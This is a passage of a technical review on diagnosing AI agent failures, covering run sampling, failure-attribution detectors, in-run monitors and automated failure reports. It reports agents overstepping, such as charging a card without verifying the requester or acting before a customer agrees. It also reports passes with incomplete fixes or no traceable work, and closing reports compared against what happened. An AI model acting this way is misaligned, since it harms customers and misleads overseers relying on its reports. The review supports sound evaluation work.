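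Their experiments on misuse mostly computed these probabilities directly from the model, which takes little compute for a chosen piece of text. An agent run also depends on what its tools return, so estimating such a small probability would usually require running each task many times. The developer also has to name the behaviour before forecasting it, so this kind of forecast could not have led anyone to the agent that renamed an account.

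### What different samples distort

Which runs a developer reads can matter as much as how many. Take again the invented set of 1,000 runs in which the agent renames an account in 40 of the 300 failures and 10 of the 700 successes. The true prevalence is 5 per cent. A developer with time to read 100 runs might choose them in three ways:

| Sample | Expected renamings | Share of the sample | Corrected estimate |
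|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs at random | 5.0 | 5.0% | not needed |
| 50 failures and 50 successes, each chosen at random | 7.4 | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| 100 failures at random | 13.3 | 13.3% | not possible |

A random sample is right on average but imprecise. The standard error here is about two percentage points, so the developer could easily get an estimate of 2 or 8 per cent. Also, 70 of the 100 runs the developer reads are successful ones, which contain few of the renamings. If a few customers or tasks account for most of the runs, they will dominate the sample too.

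Dividing the runs into groups and sampling from each is called stratified sampling. The raw share is wrong because failures make up half the sample but only 30 per cent of all runs. Weighting each group by its true share of runs corrects this, giving 0.3 × 13.3 + 0.7 × 1.4 = 5.0 per cent. This estimate is slightly more precise than the one from a random sample, and the group rates show that renaming is about nine times as common in failures as in successes. The weakness of the stratified sample is that it includes fewer successes than the random one. There is a 49 per cent chance that its 50 successful runs include no renaming, which would make the error seem always to end in failure.

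Reading only failed runs turns up the most renamings per hour, so it may be the sensible choice for someone who just wants examples of an error that matters. But it makes the error look almost three times as common as it is, and it can't separate causes of failure from habits that are equally common in successful runs, such as the misuse of evidence in the debates between models. It also leaves out every error that an agent repaired.

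Testing a fix only on tasks that failed can also make it look effective when it isn't. For example, a developer might run GLM-5.1 once on the 32 Java combinations, change the prompt and rerun only the tasks that failed. Based on the published counts, about 47 per cent of the failures would become successes even if the new prompt had no effect, because many of them were on tasks that the agent often solves.

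Sediqin and colleagues observed the same effect in both recorded passes and recorded failures. When a recorded pass was unstable, the average score over new runs was 0.12 to 0.31 lower, on a scale of 0 to 1. Recorded failures tended to improve, and the two changes nearly cancelled over all tasks. A fair test of a fix therefore includes rerunning the old prompt on the same tasks.

### Errors that leave no trace in the result

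Even a complete set of final scores may not show that many failures have the same cause. Kimi K2.6 came last on the Java benchmark with 28 points out of 100, and more runs would only have confirmed the low score. In 17 of 21 reviews of its tool use, an LLM judge found that the agent had wrapped the arguments of its tool calls in the same unnecessary extra layer. Podivilov and colleagues traced this to a fault at OpenRouter, the service through which they ran the model, rather than to the model itself. The tools worked once the arguments had the right form.

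Other errors don't lower the score at all. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors in customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents and their simulated databases come from τ²-bench, a benchmark that judges a run mainly by the final state of the database. In one example, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's booking. The agent adds it and charges Bob's card without checking who is asking. The database ends up exactly as it would have if Bob had made the request.

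To find such errors, the researchers used language models to extract business rules from each agent's prompt and tool definitions, and to infer others from general knowledge of the business. Each rule had three parts. "Given" is the situation, such as a booking made in the last 24 hours. "When" is what the customer asks for, such as a cancellation. "Then" is what the agent must, may or must not do. For each rule, the testing program set up the database and a simulated customer so that the rule applied. It then checked the messages, tool calls and final state, and two people reviewed every run.

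The program tested 504 rules three times on each of two models. It found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash violated 89 of them and Qwen-3.8-Flash violated 121. Among the runs with a violation, nobody could have detected it from the final state in 60 per cent of DeepSeek's and 59 per cent of Qwen's. Some of these runs hadn't changed the database, and the rest had left it in a state that an agent following the rules could also have produced. For instance, an agent that makes a change before the customer agrees leaves the same record as one that asks first.

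These percentages describe runs that the researchers designed to provoke violations, so they don't show how often hidden violations occur in ordinary service. Checking only final states also requires larger samples than those given above. If final states expose only 40 per cent of a pattern's cases, a pattern that occurs in 1 per cent of runs shows up in only 0.4 per cent of final states, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once takes 748 runs instead of 299. Checking final states can't reveal a violation that never changes them, however many runs are sampled.

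More runs of the same kind would not have found most of these violations either. When the simulated customer behaved straightforwardly, 504 runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash exposed violations of only 6 rules. Most of the others appeared when the customer supplied a value the agent should have looked up, agreed before hearing the details, or varied the conversation in some other way. *IntellAgent*, an existing tool that generates test conversations from an agent's written policies, found 93 confirmed violations by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 70 were violations of the same rule, which forbids stating information that came from neither the customer nor a tool.

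Testing one rule at a time also misses some violations. The three existing test methods used for comparison found 20 violated rules on one model and 25 on the other that the researchers' own program missed. Most of these violations came up in long conversations in which the customer wanted several things, such as a new booking and compensation for an old one.

How much a better prompt could help depends on the causes of the violations. Neither the prompt nor the tool definitions contained 45 of the 89 rules violated on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or 44 of the 121 violated on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Wang and colleagues attributed a much smaller share of failures, 4 per cent, to a defective task description. But Quan and colleagues deliberately searched for unwritten rules, and benchmark questions rarely depend on any. The agents broke the remaining rules, about half to two-thirds of the total, even though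 they were written down.

### Passing for the wrong reasons

An agent can also reach a correct result through a poor process. In *AgentLens*, a separate project from the Java benchmark of the same name, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 successful coding runs by eight models. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They then scored every other run on how far it followed those routes and how sensibly it moved from exploring the code to editing and testing it. They call a successful run with a low score a "Lucky Pass".

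These made up 10.7 per cent of the successes, ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Of the 122 cases, 42 reached a working solution through repeated trial and error. Another 41 contained an incomplete fix that passed because the tests didn't cover the missing part, and 19 were short runs in which the agent never checked its work. In five, the agent wandered through the code at great length. The other 15 took an unusual but valid route, so the label seems wrong for them.

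"Lucky" here describes how a run went and doesn't mean that the agent would fail on a second attempt. An incomplete fix will pass the same incomplete tests every time. Ten tasks accounted for 63 per cent of the Lucky Passes, so some of these passes may be due more to weak tests than to chance.

Sediqin and colleagues checked passes more strictly. They reran the benchmark's grading program on the saved output, tried to trace the values in the answer to a command the agent had run or a source it had read, compared the agent's closing report with what had happened, and repeated the task five times. On Agents' Last Exam, the share of passes with no traceable work behind the answer ranged from 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5 to 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that worked out a value in its own reasoning might also leave no trace, although the check allows for tasks that permit a direct answer. Only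 19 of 84 passes met all four conditions.

On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes were not rejected. Of the 104 that were, 68 were rejected because the agent did not succeed consistently across five runs. The other 36 had succeeded in all five, and their problems were found only by checking the saved output or the trajectory.

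## How well automatic detectors find the error in a single run

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) reports that annotators need 20 to 24 minutes on average to find the decisive error in one failed run, so researchers have tried to automate the work. A failure attribution program takes the record of a failed run and identifies the step that introduced the decisive error and, if several agents took part, the agent responsible. The best programs of 2026 identify the right step in about half of short runs and a little over a third of long ones. A model that has to flag a failure while the run is still going misses most failures.

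### Scores and test sets

Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the detector picks the exact step that annotators marked. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks the right agent, which is easier because one agent usually takes many steps. Some studies also accept answers within one, three or five steps of the marked one. This is generous on short runs, since a detector that always picked step 5 of a nine-step run would be within three steps of any error from step 2 to step 8.

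Most of the work uses Who&When, a collection of 184 failed attempts at research questions, which Wang and colleagues also drew on to study where errors originate. It contains 126 runs by CaptainAgent, which average about nine steps, and 58 runs by Magentic-One, which average about 52. In each run, human annotators marked the earliest decisive error and the agent that made it.

*TRAIL* instead tests whether models can find every error in a run and name its type. Four annotators with experience in software and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 records, or nearly six per record. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models tested in 2025, scored 18 per cent on research runs and 5 per cent on software runs when both the location and the type had to be right. The software records average more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the eight models to process.

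Barke and colleagues' own benchmark, also called AgentRx, has 170 failed runs from retail service, cloud maintenance, web research and other work. Annotators first marked everything that went wrong in a run, then chose the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered. Three people independently labelled 30 runs, and their agreement was high (an average kappa of 0.89).

The two benchmarks can mark different steps as the error in the same run. In one Magentic-One run, Who&When marks a failure that the orchestrator gets around by switching from the web surfer to a file-reading agent. Barke and colleagues mark a later step, where an agent invents a file or its location. A detector that picks the later step would be scored as correct on their benchmark but incorrect on Who&When.

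### Asking a model directly

The simplest method is to put the whole run into one prompt and have a model identify the step with the decisive error. A second method shows the run to the model one step at a time and stops at the first step that the model labels as the decisive error. The third is binary search, in which the model chooses the half of the run that it predicts contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

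Step-by-step reading and binary search both break a long judgement into short ones, but one wrong judgement can end the search in the wrong place. If a model reading step by step wrongly flags 3 per cent of correct steps, it reaches an error at step 30 only 41 per cent of the time (0.97²⁹). A binary search of 50 steps takes about six judgements, so a model that picks the right half 90 per cent of the time finds the error in about 53 per cent of runs (0.9⁶).

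These methods did badly with GPT-4o, an older model. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026) reran all three on half of the Who&When runs, without giving the model the correct answer to the task. Step accuracy was 15 to 22 per cent on the short runs and 5 to 14 per cent on the long ones.

Newer models do much better with direct prompting. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 51 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on short runs. On long runs, both scored 36 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39 per cent. The percentages imply only about 28 long runs, so the difference between 36 and 39 per cent is a single run.

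### Tracing where a wrong result came from

An error often reappears in later steps that rely on it, and a model reading the whole run may identify one of those steps as the original error. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having a model map how information moves through the run. Their method, DeFA, links each tool request to its result and each conclusion to the earlier steps it used. It then marks suspicious steps and follows the links back to their sources and forward to their effects. In a final call, the model compares the candidate steps and chooses one as the original error.

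In one example from Who&When, a team of agents has to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. The web surfer retrieves a table at step 12, the assistant compares the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the answer as five, but the correct answer is six. DeFA links step 12 to step 16 and step 16 to step 19, so the error could be in any of the three.

The table retrieved at step 12 had the information the team needed: it lists *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16 the assistant put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*, and step 19 only passed on the resulting count. DeFA identifies step 16 as the error, as the annotators did.

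*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also traces dependencies, but it first uses the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed answer to work out how the task should go. It leaves out the intermediate steps at this stage because a run built on an early mistake can look internally consistent. It then labels how pairs of suspicious steps are related, for example whether the later step corrects the earlier one, builds on it or introduces a new error. FALAT drops candidates whose effects never reach the final answer, keeps up to three, and has a model judge whether fixing each would have made the run succeed. Its best step accuracy was 46 per cent on short Who&When runs and 29 per cent on long ones.

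### Checking each step against rules

A program can also look for steps that break a rule, as Barke and colleagues do. Their method has a model write some rules from the tool definitions and any company policy before it reads the run, and others as it reads. Each rule includes a condition for when it applies. In one retail run, the agent fetched a product's details and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. The model wrote a rule to count the available shirts in the tool's reply and compare the total with the agent's claim. The claim failed the check, and the method logged the violation with its evidence. A judge model then read the run and the log and chose the first violation that was enough to explain the failure.

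With GPT-5 as the judge, adding the violations raised step accuracy from 30 to 43 per cent on retail runs and from 52 to 62 per cent on a mixed set from other benchmarks, but only from 33 to 34 per cent on Magentic-One runs. A cheaper version that writes all its rules at once costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

Real violations can still lead a judge to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on having the file. The log highlighted step 51, where a content filter blocked a request, so the judge attributed the error to the filter.

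The difficulty for a detector is picking the decisive error from many real ones. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, of which only 50 were decisive. Agents later repaired 62 per cent of the other 331. A further 31 per cent persisted to the end, and 7 per cent went uncorrected but had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used.

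The program TrajDebug follows each error after it occurs. To record an error, it must quote both the wrong statement and the instruction or earlier result that contradicts it. It sets aside errors that the agent repaired with little effort or that had no later effect. A model then chooses among the errors that had a lasting effect or took more than half of the run to repair.

### Comparing methods on the same runs

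Deng and colleagues ran eight methods on all 184 Who&When runs. These are five of them with GLM-5.2 as the underlying model:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
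| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA is clearly the best at naming the exact step, but it helps much less if a developer is willing to read a few steps on either side. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, the single prompt came within three steps of the error slightly more often than DeFA did (72.8 versus 69.0 per cent).

The single prompt's low exact score looks a little suspicious because it rises by 29 points when a neighbouring step counts as correct. The model may often have found the right place but given the wrong step number. Qi and colleagues also gave whole runs to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in one prompt, and their figures work out to 35 per cent over the same 184 runs, compared with the 15 per cent that Deng and colleagues report for that model. The prompt's wording or step numbering probably explains much of the difference, so part of DeFA's lead over the single prompt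 may come from a poor prompt.

Qi and colleagues compared methods on each type of run separately, again without giving any of them the correct answer. They added 486 labelled runs of their own, from customer service tasks (τ²-Bench) and long coding tasks (SWE-Bench Pro). The table gives exact step accuracy, with the average run length at the top:

| Method | Who&When, short (9 steps) | Who&When, long (52 steps) | Customer service (29 steps) | Coding (120 steps) |
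|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one prompt | 28.6% | 13.8% | 41.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one prompt | 46.8% | 20.7% | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one prompt | 46.8% | 27.6% | 45.3% | 17.4% |
| AgentRx | 41.3% | 25.9% | 36.3% | 5.8% |
| TrajDebug | 48.4% | 22.4% | 52.8% | 24.4% |

No method did best on every set of runs. A single prompt to Claude Opus 4.6 beat both more elaborate methods on the long Who&When runs. TrajDebug did best on the coding runs, but still missed the step marked as the error three times out of four.

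An inexact diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that turns past runs into written advice for an agent. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same system ran without the diagnoses.

### Why direct prompting often fails

Small models may contain information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each model over Who&When transcripts and saved its internal activations at the end of every step. They trained a probe, which is a linear classifier, to distinguish the steps marked as faulty from the rest using these activations. For a new run, the probe's prediction is the step with the highest score.

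With Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting methods got 14 per cent of steps right on short runs and 7 per cent on long runs. The probe got 48 per cent and 29 per cent. Zheng and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the components that select earlier text for the model to use, tended to focus on the marked step. Feeding this selection into the heads with the most influence on the written answer raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs from 14 to 30 per cent.

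They conclude that models encode the answer but fail to express it. The second experiment supports this, but the gap between probe and prompt is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted models had none. The probe may partly have learned what sort of step annotators tend to mark, rather than how to recognise the mistake. Nobody probed the large models. On the short runs, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52 per cent from prompting alone, higher than any small model's probe, so its remaining errors may have another cause.

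### Detectors that learn from earlier runs

Labelling steps is expensive, so some detectors learn from runs without step labels. OAT trains only on successful runs and looks for departures from them. SOAP, by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, uses failed runs instead. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so SOAP gives a high score to steps whose internal representation in a language model fits the usual patterns poorly.

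The strangest step is often a late symptom, such as a string of failed retries. SOAP therefore adds part of each later step's score to the earlier steps it relied on:

final score = own score + γ × average score of the later steps that depend on it

The average gives more weight to later steps that depend more on the step being scored. SOAP estimates this dependence from the model's attention, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a wrong click has a score of 0.4 and the failed retry that follows has 0.9. If γ is 0.7 and the run ends there, the click's final score is 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.03, above the retry's 0.9.

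With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the marked step in 48 per cent of short Who&When runs and 34 per cent of long ones. OAT, with the same model, found it in 17 and 10 per cent. SOAP needs some labels, because the researchers used a fifth of the labelled runs to choose its settings.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no new training. It compares the probability a model gives each token after reinforcement learning with the probability the earlier version gives it. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the earlier version gives it 0.3, the token's score is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the score is −1.39. The method combines the token scores for each step and identifies the step with the lowest result as the error. On the long Who&When runs, it came close to AgenTracer,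 a model trained specifically for failure attribution.

### Inserted errors are easier to find

According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's developers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. They therefore know exactly where each error is without having to label the runs.

Detectors score far higher on Who&When Pro than on natural failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that ranks steps by the words and word fragments in them. It identified the exact step where the error occurred in 91 per cent of the text runs in Who&When Pro, but in only 27 per cent of the natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant. DeFA's best result was 80 per cent on a sample of Who&When Pro and 53 per cent on Who&When.

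Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserting an error into a run can leave clues to its location that are unrelated to the mistake itself. In 310 of 311 runs by one household-task agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Models fine-tuned to find these errors scored almost 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without the fine-tuning lost at most 9.

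A third benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted and natural errors. A classifier given only the words of the current turn found 66 per cent of the inserted errors and 20 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 and 55 per cent respectively. Their overall scores were identical, so a developer who compared only those scores might choose the classifier without realising that it misses most natural errors.

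### Rerunning with one step changed

All of these detectors work from the record alone. A more direct test, called counterfactual replay, restores the run to its state just before a suspected step, replaces that step with a corrected one and lets the agent continue. Zheng and colleagues note that the debugging system DoVer intervenes in runs to check suspected causes. According to Deng and colleagues, AgenTracer's developers produced its training labels using replays and inserted errors.

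One successful replay is weak evidence that a correction helped, because the agent might have succeeded without it. In the coding run that Shen and colleagues restarted repeatedly, the agent succeeded in 28 per cent of continuations started just before the decisive step. If a correction raised that to 70 per cent, a developer would need about 19 continuations with it and 19 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This calculation uses the same error rates as the earlier one for benchmark scores.

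Replay also requires an environment that the developer can restore. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can't undo sending an email or deleting a file. Replay therefore suits sandboxes much better than live systems.

### What the labels leave uncertain

Several steps in one run may meet the definition of a decisive error. In the film example, correcting the count at step 19 would also have made the run succeed. Benchmarks then take the earliest such step as the decisive error, a rule that *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states explicitly.

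When a run has two independent errors, the choice of the decisive step depends on how well one assumes the agent would have done after the correction. Suppose the assistant had also left out a second film at step 17. Correcting step 16 alone would still give a wrong answer if the agent carried on as before, but it would give the right answer if every later step went correctly. Qi and colleagues word the definition in the second way. Rafi and colleagues handle such cases by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would save the run, although they score mostly single steps.

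People find long runs harder to label too. Three annotators marked each of Qi and colleagues' runs, and their agreement was 0.91 on customer service but 0.67 on coding. In 8 per cent of the coding runs, no two annotators chose the same step. Shen and colleagues' restarts suggested that even an agreed label may be wrong, in which case a detector that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce their errors.

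Another weakness of the long half of Who&When is that 26 of its 58 runs ended in a harness crash. Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 Magentic-One runs from the collection and attributed about nine of the failures to a safety filter or an access restriction. A detector that identified the filter as the cause might be right and still be scored as wrong.

These test sets also contain only failed runs, and the detector is given that information in advance. In ordinary use, somebody first has to work out which runs failed. Oh et al. had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score complete customer service runs by four small models. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 on airline tasks and from 0.66 to 0.90 on retail tasks. Because the runs came from different tasks, even these figures may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

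### Raising the alarm during a run

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a monitor could catch failures early enough to act on them. They cut off 300 failed and 300 successful runs from their terminal study at various points, which gave 2,659 partial runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each partial run without knowing how the full run ended and judged whether it had already passed lock-in, the step after which annotators saw no recovery.

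The monitor's alarms were correct 82 per cent of the time (its precision). But when given only the name of the task, it flagged just 18.2 per cent of the partial runs that had passed lock-in (its recall). Its median lead time was zero steps, and it flagged fewer than 9 per cent of failures before lock-in.

Telling the monitor the task's main requirements raised its recall to 28.8 per cent. The improvement depended on the kind of error:

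| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Missing knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| Unverified assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Outside obstacle | 38% | 42% |

An outside obstacle usually shows in the agent's behaviour. To detect a broken requirement, though, a monitor needs the same specification as the agent. Even with that specification, the monitor missed more than three-quarters of the failures that began with an ignored requirement.

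The monitor's precision would also be lower where failures are rarer than in this balanced test. On early parts of successful runs, it raised false alarms 2 to 3 per cent of the time. Suppose it checks each of 1,000 runs once, and 50 of them have passed lock-in. At a recall of 28.8 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2.5 per cent, it would flag about 14 of those 50 runs and 24 of the other 950. A developer could read the 38 flagged runs in a day or two, but the monitor would miss the other 36 failures.

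## Finding failure patterns across many trajectories

Suppose a developer runs a failure attribution program on the 300 failures in the invented set of 1,000 runs and counts the diagnoses that mention a renamed account. The count won't show how common the pattern is, partly because the program never reads the successful runs and often picks the wrong step. It also names only one error per run, so if an agent renamed an account and then messaged the wrong colleague, the program may name only the message. Even when it finds the renaming, it may describe it as an edited user record in one run and as an agent posing as a colleague in another, so somebody has to recognize that these are the same error.

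Developers usually start by reading runs. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest looking at runs that came close to a step limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and tasks with mixed results. They add that patterns found this way aren't rigorous evidence until someone tests them systematically. Measuring how common a pattern is requires applying one definition in the same way to failed and successful runs.

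### From a guess to a tested pattern

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system that they built at Scale AI to automate both the reading and the testing. It works in four steps:

1. An LLM agent called the Orchestrator receives a question, such as which errors recur in a set of runs, and sends out several Scouts.
2. Each Scout, also an LLM agent, explores a sample of usually 50 to 200 runs. It proposes hypotheses, with quotations as evidence and a guess at how common each pattern is.
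3. The Orchestrator gives each promising hypothesis to an Investigator. The Investigator has a smaller model answer the same question about each run, saves the answers as a new column in a table of runs, and compares them with the outcomes. It then marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
4. After as many rounds as it needs, the Orchestrator writes a report from the confirmed findings, each with a prevalence and cited runs.

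Scouts also look for steps that agents left out. A search can't find missing text, so a Scout predicts what an agent would have written if it had taken the step, searches for that text, and compares the runs that contain it with the rest.

The testing is less strict in practice than the design suggests. The Investigators' instructions let them use a large representative subset instead of every run. When Manglik and colleagues capped spending at $10 or $25 per report for long runs, the money ran out before the Orchestrator sent any Investigators, so those reports contained only untested hypotheses.

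### Silent computation failures

One finding comes from 250 runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions that the agent could research on the web or work out in Python. It answered 59 correctly. In 94 of the 112 failed runs that used Python, the report found a "silent computation failure": the code ran without an error message but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The same 94 runs give three different percentages:

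| Group of runs | Calculation | Share with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that used Python | 94 / 112 | 84% |
| All failed runs | 94 / 191 | 49% |
| All runs | 94 / 250 | 38% |

Manglik and colleagues could confirm the figure of 112 from the recorded outcomes and tool calls. The figure of 94 depends on a language model's reading of the runs, which their check couldn't verify. The pattern is also nearly true by definition. If the code runs cleanly and the answer is wrong, a model that knows the outcome will easily conclude that the mathematics was wrong, even if the agent misread the output.

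The report adds that cross-checking caught the mistake in none of 19 runs, because the agents checked their results within the same wrong model. That explanation is plausible, but if cross-checks caught 14 per cent of such mistakes, there would still be a 6 per cent chance of their catching none in 19 runs. If the 19 were all failed runs, as seems likely, the count would also leave out any run that a cross-check had saved.

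A finding from spreadsheet tasks is much easier to verify. Agents wrote Excel formulas into cells with a Python library that stores a formula as text and doesn't calculate the result. The report attributed 84 per cent of that round's failures to these uncalculated formulas, and a developer could confirm this by opening the files.

Both task sets had only one run per task, so comparing failed runs with successful ones also meant comparing harder tasks with easier ones.

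### Did the reports lead to better agents?

Manglik and colleagues tested their reports on professional software engineers who develop LLM agents. In the first trial, 12 engineers each received one report, without knowing which system had written it, and had 90 minutes to improve an agent for spreadsheet tasks. Six received a report from Insights Generator and six received one from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had also divided the work between scouts and investigators but had no shared table of runs. The researchers then ran each modified agent three times on 100 new tasks. In a second trial, 16 engineers had two hours to improve an agent for long tasks in law, banking and consulting (APEX-Agents).

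| Version of the agent | Spreadsheets | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| Modified with the Claude Code report | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| Modified with the Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 20.5% |

On spreadsheets, the gains were 30.4 and 16.2 points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). Only 12 of the 924 ways to divide the 12 engineers' scores into two groups of six produce a difference this large. On APEX-Agents, the difference was about three tasks out of 144 (p = 0.053).

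All the engineers in a group worked from the same report, so the trial compares two particular reports rather than two systems in general. No group worked without a report, so the 30.4 points include whatever a good engineer would have achieved without one.

A second experiment suggests that this could be a lot. Here a coding agent made the changes over several rounds, with fresh runs and a fresh report each time. The researchers chose the best round using a separate set of validation tasks, and these are the scores of the chosen versions on test tasks:

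| What the coding agent received | Spreadsheets, trial 1 | Spreadsheets, trial 2 | APEX-Agents, of 144 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and Insights Generator reports | 80% | 88% | 28 |
| Source code and Claude Code reports | 76% | 82% | 23 |
| Source code and raw trajectories | not run | 83% | 39 |
| Source code only | 80% | 76% | 35 |

The unmodified agents scored 41 to 44 per cent on spreadsheets and averaged 31 tasks on APEX-Agents. Most of the improvement on spreadsheets therefore came without a human or model reading any runs. Insights Generator reached 42 tasks on APEX-Agents in its best round, the highest score of any method, but a developer would have needed the test results to know which round to keep. Each APEX-Agents figure comes from a single trial, so differences of a few tasks mean little.

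Working from source code alone is also risky. In the second round of the first spreadsheet trial, the coding agent added an instruction to write a best estimate rather than leave a value empty, and the pass rate fell from 80 to 58 per cent. Manglik and colleagues traced 12 of 13 regressions to cells that should have stayed blank.

### How language models ranked the reports

Manglik and colleagues also had language models compare reports in pairs and choose the one that would be more useful for fixing the agent. These are average win rates on the spreadsheet tasks and Humanity's Last Exam:

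| System that wrote the report | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator | 76% | 80% |
| Insights Generator, one general kind of subagent | 66% | 65% |
| Claude Code with scouts and investigators | 61% | 64% |
| Analysts who read single runs, with findings merged afterwards | 51% | 47% |
| Insights Generator, Orchestrator only | 30% | 32% |
| One Claude Code session | 15% | 25% |
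| A model that calls itself on parts of the record | 11% | 14% |

All these systems wrote their reports using Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the first judge's model. The second judge's ranking was nearly the same, so the first judge's ranking is unlikely to be explained by bias toward its own model.

But the judges may have been rewarding the wrong things. When the researchers removed findings that the cited runs didn't support, the judges preferred the unfiltered report in 13 of 16 comparisons. Twelve human experts, who scored individual findings on a scale of 1 to 5, put Insights Generator and Claude Code almost level, at 4.25 and 4.22. (The experts agreed poorly with one another, so their ratings don't settle much either.)

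Another measure, coverage, is the share of known patterns for which a report cites at least one relevant run. The list of known patterns pools the findings of the systems being compared, so a pattern they all missed didn't lower any system's score. On spreadsheets, Insights Generator had lower coverage than Claude Code with scouts and investigators, at 87 per cent compared with 93 per cent.

Purely statistical methods did very badly. One ranked tool calls, error messages and phrases by how much more often they occurred in failed runs. Another tested 40 to 60 features of each run, such as counts, for links with failure. These two methods, and two versions that added a summary written by a language model, won none of 48 comparisons with Insights Generator. This makes sense for errors like the silent computation failures, which produce no error message and involve an ordinary tool call. However,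 the statistical reports cost less than 30 cents each, compared with $17 to $174 for Insights Generator on Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody tested whether engineers could use the statistical reports.

The ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, also suggest that reading the content matters. With a $50 cap on APEX-Agents, the coding agent's best round solved 34 tasks using the full system's reports, and 19 without the tool that has a model answer the same question about every run. Removing the subagents, their separate roles or the Python environment lowered the total by two to four tasks, which is within the noise.

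All of this evidence comes from the team that built the system.

### Counting with fixed rules

A language model may answer differently when someone asks it the same question again, but a fixed rule gives the same count every time. TraceProbe, by Shu and colleagues, sorts the steps of coding runs into nine types of action and then applies exact rules. For example, a search loop is at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test in between. These are the shares of their 2,500 runs that matched three of the rules:

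| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41% | 56% | 34% | 68% |
| Same file read three times within ten actions, with no edit to it | 34% | 45% | 26% | 52% |
| No test at the end of the run | 63% | 58% | 60% | 63% |

By the published counts, 34 per cent of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 22 per cent of runs without one. A developer who stopped every run at its first search loop would therefore stop about two runs that would have succeeded for each one that would have failed. Some of the 12-point gap reflects task difficulty, since search loops are twice as common on hard tasks.

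Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Search loops appeared in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 45 per cent on the first benchmark, and were again more common in failures than in successes. Another pattern, in which the agent repeatedly read a file, made an edit that didn't last and read the file again, was more common in failures on the first benchmark but in successes on SWE-Bench Pro.

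Rules work less well when agents can express the same thing in many ways. To measure how often agents refused cybersecurity tasks, Dubois and colleagues searched the runs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but reading the runs revealed clear refusals that contained none of these words.

### How often an error ends in failure

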